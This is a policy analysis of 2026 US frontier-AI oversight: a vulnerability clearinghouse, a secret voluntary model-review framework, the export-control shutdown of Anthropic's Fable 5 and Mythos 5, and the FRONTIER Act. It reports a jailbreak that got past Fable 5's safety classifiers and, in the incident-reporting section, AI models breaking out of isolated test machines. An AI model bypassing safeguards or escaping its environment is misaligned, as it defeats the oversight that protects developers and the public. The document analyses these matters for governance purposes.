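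If several companies use capable models to scan the same pump-control program, its maker may receive many reports of the same flaw, mixed with reports of flaws that do not exist. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scans, confirm which flaws are real, rank them and help distribute the repairs. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

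The order also told CISA to issue binding directives for civilian federal agencies. On 10 June CISA published Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to repair flaws within deadlines of 3 to 60 days and lets them leave the least urgent until a scheduled upgrade. Inside Privacy lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected machine?
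- Are attackers already known to be using the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step of using it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The third question is the most directly relevant to AI, because an agent that can carry out a whole attack on its own can repeat it against thousands of machines. The directive does not bind hospitals, banks or utilities, though CISA encouraged everyone to adopt similar practices.

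The order instead offers these operators help by directing CISA to make security tools easier to obtain, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. This could narrow the gap the Treasury found between large and small institutions in 2024, when small banks lacked the data to train their own fraud detection. But even with access to a model, a small water utility would still need someone who can test a patch and install it without stopping the pumps.

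None of these tasks restores the yearly assessments of AI risk in each sector that lapsed with Biden's order. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, so officials would not learn from it how many utilities let AI set the chlorine dose, or how often the AI gets the dose wrong.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it at a meeting with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The order is public, but the framework, the threshold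 and the list of trusted partners are not.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

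These safeguards address a real danger, because a government copy of an unreleased model gives thieves a second target. If the limits also apply to the developer's own staff, they would reduce the risks of internal use that Kwon and Casper described, at least for a month. But by then employees may have been using the model for much longer than a month, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The "state-of-the-art" condition already exempts open models that are less capable than the best closed ones. The exclusion therefore matters only if an open model catches up, which is when officials would most want to test it. The exclusion does spare volunteer projects and small companies from a process that requires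 secure storage and access logs.

### Which developers have taken part

OpenAI went through a review before the framework existed. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got it.

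On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In early September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, the first model the company placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability. He calls the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and says of its voluntary nature, "But we of course did it."

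None of these reviews is known to have produced a public report, unlike the joint American and British tests of 2024. After Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried it out, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders know that officials examined GPT-5.6 and Astra, but not whether the officials found any dangers, whether the developers fixed them or whether 30 days was enough time for a review.

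### Compared with the duty of 2023

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations, under the interim threshold | Those the NSA director selects after classified cyber tests |
| Obligation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| When officials learn of a model | When the company plans or trains it | When the developer chooses to ask; access comes near release |
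| What they receive | The company's account of its training, security and red-team results | The model itself |
| Risks | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control | Cyberattacks, and perhaps other national security risks under the framework |
| Open models | Covered | Reportedly excluded |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | No provision |

The 2026 order improves on the earlier one in one respect. A test of hacking ability measures the danger directly, so it can identify an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models. Officials who can run the model also depend less on the company's account of it.

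Under Biden's order, officials learned about a planned training run months in advance, whereas the 2026 process starts when a developer brings them a model to test. Developers may ask about models "under development", but at the August meeting officials asked for nearly finished ones. Testing nearly finished models makes sense because post-training and safeguards change how a model behaves. However, officials may learn nothing about a model during the earlier months, when someone could steal it or employees could misuse it.

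The focus on cyberattacks also leaves a gap in the coverage of biological risks. Biden's order required developers of covered models to report biological red-team results. The tests in Executive Order 14409 measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives expert help with dangerous pathogens but is mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold unless the framework's undefined "national security risks" include biology. CAISI can still run biological tests under its own agreements.

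The two approaches could work together, though neither order included both. Officials would use training notifications to learn which models to expect, and tests near release to find out what those models can do.

### What a president can order without Congress

Supporters of the voluntary design can argue, much as Just Security does, that the president had no stronger option. A general licensing requirement would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block a licensing system with no plausible basis in law.

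This is probably right about licences for all frontier models, but a president may be able to order more than voluntary review. Biden required reports under the Defense Production Act, and although scholars disputed whether the law allowed this, no court struck the requirement down. A reporting requirement is also much easier to defend than a licence. Trump could have tried to use the same law to require reports on cyber capabilities. Even Mehra, a critic of Biden's order, expected courts to defer to a president who asked about vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries could use.

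A president can also use existing laws against particular models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two released models. Such powers let officials stop one company's product without setting a standard that other companies can follow.

### Voluntary in name

Critics who say the review is compulsory in practice mainly cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, also sees the export controls as an implicit threat to any developer that declines a request. It notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls took effect.

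The White House disagrees. On the day of the signing it wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that would chill free speech and innovation. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary but made its reluctance clear. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company as complaining that limited access "keeps the best tools from users" and explaining that a "short-term step" was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

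Developers can lawfully refuse a review, but none is known to have done so, and the consequences of refusal are unclear. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, since a review can reassure customers and reveal flaws before criminals find them. Altman told Axios that close work with government institutes would become more important, and according to Just Security, an OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Still, a firm that gives up a planned launch at the government's request, soon after a rival lost two products, is under more pressure than "voluntary" suggests. Developers of models that match Mythos face the most pressure, while those with much weaker models face little.

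Procurement could also make the review compulsory, because a company that wants to sell to the government must accept its conditions. Procurement is already used this way for the repair of software flaws. CISA's directive binds only agencies, but it tells them to check whether their contracts need changes. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, then made matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 for any cloud company that wants to keep its federal customers.

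No comparable rule is known for the review of models. Executive Order 14409 does not make federal contracts depend on review. In the spring, officials discussed a Pentagon testing plan that would have come closer, since it covered models that governments use, but the order does not include it. The Defense Department's attempt to remove Anthropic from military work, which began in March, shows how much pressure a large customer can apply, but that dispute was about contract terms and began before the review process existed. On present evidence, procurement explains little of the developers' cooperation, though a single clause in future contracts could change that.

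### Secrecy and discretion

The order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the framework. Classifying the tests makes sense because their questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and a developer that saw them could train a model to score badly and escape designation. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may take part, how officials choose trusted partners or what happens after a bad result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

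Secrecy also affects competition. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were briefed, and that smaller and open-source developers feared the process would entrench the largest firms' closed models. Companies that were briefed can plan their launches around criteria that others have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework's text.

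Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but feared that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was already fighting, such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But a company that suspected unfair treatment would struggle to prove it without published criteria, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

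The White House could answer much of this criticism by publishing the framework's definitions and its rules for choosing partners while keeping the tests classified. It had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access to American models that its 2024 joint tests depended on.

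## June 2026: an export-control order takes two released models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two models it had released that week. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### Three days on the market

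Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. As Anthropic described them at launch, Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was only for approved defenders of important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 ran alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no safeguards against hacking requests.

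Anthropic admitted that it probably could not prevent every bypass. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks, and had found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. According to an official, the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of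 a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The demand covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all customers.

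The shutdown also affected users outside the United States. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). American firms had to look for hidden uses of the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's software might automatically send requests to a controlled model on behalf of a foreign employee.

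Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, and to the foreign employees of both those institutions and Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

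### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

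Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks about Fable.

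Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. After more investigation, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced an equivalent demonstration.

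That is good evidence that these particular results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, which was Sacks's concern. Anthropic answered that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot check the company's account of it.

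Some independent experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The government's case is harder to assess because it has not published its own technical analysis.

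Anthropic changed the model anyway, training a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

### How a private letter became binding

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS, the bureau that proposed the quarterly reports in 2024, enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually changes the regulations by publishing a rule.

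An "is informed" letter is faster because it takes effect immediately. In it, BIS privately tells one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds the instrument familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

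The order also applied inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa is one, even though BIS's 2024 proposal would have required her to file reports as a "U.S. person".

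Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

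The regulation on military intelligence fits the order poorly, because it concerns a short list of countries and the order covered many more nationalities, including Canadians and Koreans. The interim power raises the question of whether Lutnick followed the consultation and public notice that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked him this in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*. The letter contains twelve questions about the order.

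Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not require such review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied the order was "based on a phone call". He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and that such assessments were CAISI's job. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the government needs to explain why it still considered the risk unacceptable.

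### Weights, answers and remote use

Even a letter with a sound procedure can only restrict an export, so the order's legality depends on what Anthropic was exporting.

Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, because a company can hand them over as a file. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights on the control list for the first time and limited chip exports to particular countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. But an "is informed" letter can cover any item subject to the export regulations, so the end of the rule does not by itself exempt weights from export controls.

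Anthropic's customers never receive the models' weights. They send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. It would not have justified cutting off a customer in Toronto.

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might therefore count as an export, but an answer unrelated to any controlled item would not. This theory avoids the problem with weights, because the user does receive the answer.

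But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help anyone build. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and that BIS has said potential access to technology alone is not a release. A control on dangerous answers would justify requiring Anthropic to block those answers. To justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was disputed.

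Only the broadest theory would justify the whole order. It holds that using the model remotely is itself an export, and it has the least support in existing law. BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and companies still rely on those opinions.

Commerce could reply that a model differs from ordinary software because a rival can copy much of its ability through distillation. Anthropic has built a classifier to guard against this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing the model to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is persuasive for occasional users, but less so for someone who sends millions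 of requests to copy the model.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology covered by the export regulations. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence for this reading, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not determine what a 2018 law means.

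No court is known to have ruled on these questions. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The government could therefore use the same legal theory in another letter, although the theory looks weak when applied to remote use.

### The power to stop a model

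Both sides agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The case for acting quickly is that nobody can take back a stolen or copied capability, so an official who waits for every fact to be settled may act too late. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes the cautious course as suspending access first and settling the technical merits later.

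The disagreement was about what should trigger such a power. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on any model with a sensitive ability from controls only on models that add to what adversaries can already do. Anthropic's defence relied on the second test, which keeps controls rare but, like the marginal-risk approach in NIST's drafts, can miss danger that builds up in small steps. Controls based on ability alone are simpler to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model.

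Anthropic proposed a way to make the second test more precise by scoring each bypass on four criteria. On the public evidence, the June bypass would look like this:

| Criterion | Question | The bypass reported in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Does it go beyond what existing tools can do? | Little or no gain, according to Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few, according to Anthropic |
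| Ease of use in an attack | How much skill and effort does an attacker need? | Not publicly established |
| Discoverability | How easily can others find it? | Amazon reported it two days after release; use by others is disputed |

A company should not be the only judge of its own score. But a published scale would at least let officials say which score they disputed and why.

Without such standards, it was also hard to tell whether Anthropic had been treated the same as other developers. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection between the order and that dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic had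 advertised Mythos 5 as the world's most capable model for cybersecurity, which lends some support to the official's explanation.

A federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation on 27 August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation. The ruling came months after the Pentagon acted, which shows why a company would want written reasons and a quick appeal. It concerned a different department and a different law, so it does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite.

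Officials could act quickly and still treat developers fairly. They could suspend a model for a few days on initial evidence, give the developer that evidence in confidence, and then have to persuade an independent reviewer to extend the suspension. Congress could set such limits on the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill.

### Whether earlier warning would have helped

Officials already knew about Fable 5. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Axios' source said only that the government had been notified several times and had not objected. Both sources were on Anthropic's side. The difference between approving and not objecting matters because a government that has not objected may not have finished its work.

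A notice at the start of training would not have revealed the bypass, because the flaw was in the safeguards around the finished model, and Anthropic did most of its work on those later. More testing before release might have found the bypass, since Amazon reported it only two days after the launch. Anthropic could then have trained the new classifier before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

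Testing before release can't rule out a universal bypass. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, and every hour has the same independent chance of success, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. After release, the public might spend 100,000 hours looking. Even at a hundredth of that maximum rate, they would find three bypasses on average. Governments therefore need a plan for bypasses found after release, however carefully they test beforehand.

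No such plan existed in June. The voluntary review process under Trump's new order was not due until August, and no published standard linked a test result to a restriction. If officials and Anthropic had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify a withdrawal, Amazon's report might have led to a repair or a brief pause instead of an 18-day shutdown. Without that agreement, the two sides could have had the same argument before the launch.

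The order may also affect what developers tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make them less open with officials, because Anthropic had shown officials its model and still had to take it offline. Kessler expected the threat of BIS action to encourage cooperation. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

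## July to December 2026: federal bills and a voluntary accord

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline on 12 June 2026, members of Congress had been discussing a draft federal law on frontier AI for about a week. The sponsors' summary of the draft mentions no power to suspend a model. The bill they introduced in July would create that power, with time limits and a right of appeal that Anthropic had not had.

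### From the White House framework to a draft bill

According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House had told Congress in March that it wanted to promote innovation without new regulatory bodies and to preempt state AI laws. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, required Congress to act.

In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which went well beyond the White House's light approach. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and hire a licensed private organisation to check their work. The draft would have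 given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. It would also have protected whistleblowers and offered grants to maintainers of critical open-source software.

The draft would have preempted, for three years, any state law that specifically targeted AI model development. Supporters of both parties opposed this clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complaining that the draft takes the floor set by the states and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

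California would have lost little of what it already had, because the draft used the same revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadline as SB 53. The draft would have extended the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois to 15 days, and all three states would have lost the chance to add rules as models improved. LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted a federal law soon because it thought the government had improvised its response that month, using powers never designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process.

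### Which companies the July bill would cover

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill kept the core of the 269-page draft, which dealt with frontier models, and dropped most of the rest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

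Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its other duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency report at release; incident reports |
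| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also registration, a published framework, a yearly compliance audit and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also regular assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test resembles one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. It would cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and $4 billion in spending over three years would count as large, although it would fall below the states' threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up that spent the same amount but sold nothing would be exempt from the main duties.

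The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is a serious flaw, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. The bill would even direct officials to consider advances in algorithms when they set the threshold, though such advances would usually be a reason to lower it. It would not require transparency or incident reports for models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that level, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

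### Registration, frameworks and incident reports

A large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department, similar to New York's requirement. Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed, and a company that failed to file could owe $10,000 a day.

The statement would identify the company and its owners but not its planned training runs. It could also arrive after a run had ended, because a newly qualifying company would have 90 days to file. If such a company's first covered run started on 1 May and took twelve weeks, it would end on 24 July, but the statement would not be due until 30 July.

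The safety framework would cover much the same topics as the state laws, but Commerce would set minimum requirements by regulation. Developers could redact the published version but would have to send officials the full text. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would get the auditor's full report from the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives them only a redacted copy, while the general clause on redactions entitles them to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes in redacted form.

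The incident rules are stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report theft of weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and 24 hours to alert the police if lives were in imminent danger. In her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Lori Trahan cited a model's escape from a test environment as a reason for incident reporting.

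The bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated machines the company had placed them on, which fits the ordinary meaning well. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because a set-up mistake had connected its models to the internet and they were carrying out their assigned task. A company in Anthropic's position could argue that it had lost track of its model's surroundings but had not lost control of the model.

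Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. The July bill does let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but this channel doesn't cover other violations. The bill also dropped the June draft's protection against retaliation, so an employee fired for reporting an incident would have to rely on other laws.

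### Licensed verifiers

The yearly compliance audit would check whether a company had kept its promises, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body, to judge whether those promises were good enough. No US state requires this.

The verifier would see unredacted records and interview staff, and its work would cover internal use as well as released models. It would report to Commerce and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so the company could not edit the findings first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the fixes were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

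To meet the standard for these judgements, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Many people would refuse a risk of that size, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers. Nobody can measure the probability precisely. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss would be between $1 billion and $100 billion a year, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The standard is still more definite than NIST's advice to follow the organisation's own "risk tolerances", and the verifier would apply it rather than the developer.

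An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the regulations. The Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms all other under secretaries of commerce. The bill does not mention CAISI, the part of the government with experience testing models, and it drops the $100 million a year. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

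Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce issued that licence as soon as the rules were ready, the assessment requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This includes stopping a training run, which Biden's order gave no official the power to do. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

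With the longest delays that the text allows, a case would run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order |
| 10 | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 134 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

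At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer and decide the outcome. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

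Anthropic's shutdown in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without any ordinary review by a judge. Anthropic would still have been better off, because it would have received the basis for the order, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that could satisfy officials. It had none of these when it switched the models off. The power is backed by fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

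The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's in June, which cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A future secretary could give the same reason, deny that it was a catastrophic risk as the bill defines the term, and use export controls again.

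### Preemption and the next Congress

The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It covers state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Trahan's office had said that the June draft would also displace a California law on summaries of training data, but that law would probably survive the July text because it does not concern catastrophic risk. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since the clause lists no employment rules.

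In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the June draft's narrower preemption and called the draft the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though she also had doubts about it. The narrower preemption clause has no expiry date, whereas the earlier one would have lapsed after three years.

Preemption would begin on the day of enactment because the bill sets no later date, but the federal duty to publish a framework would begin up to a year later, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. California could therefore lose its own reports months before federal officials received any. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

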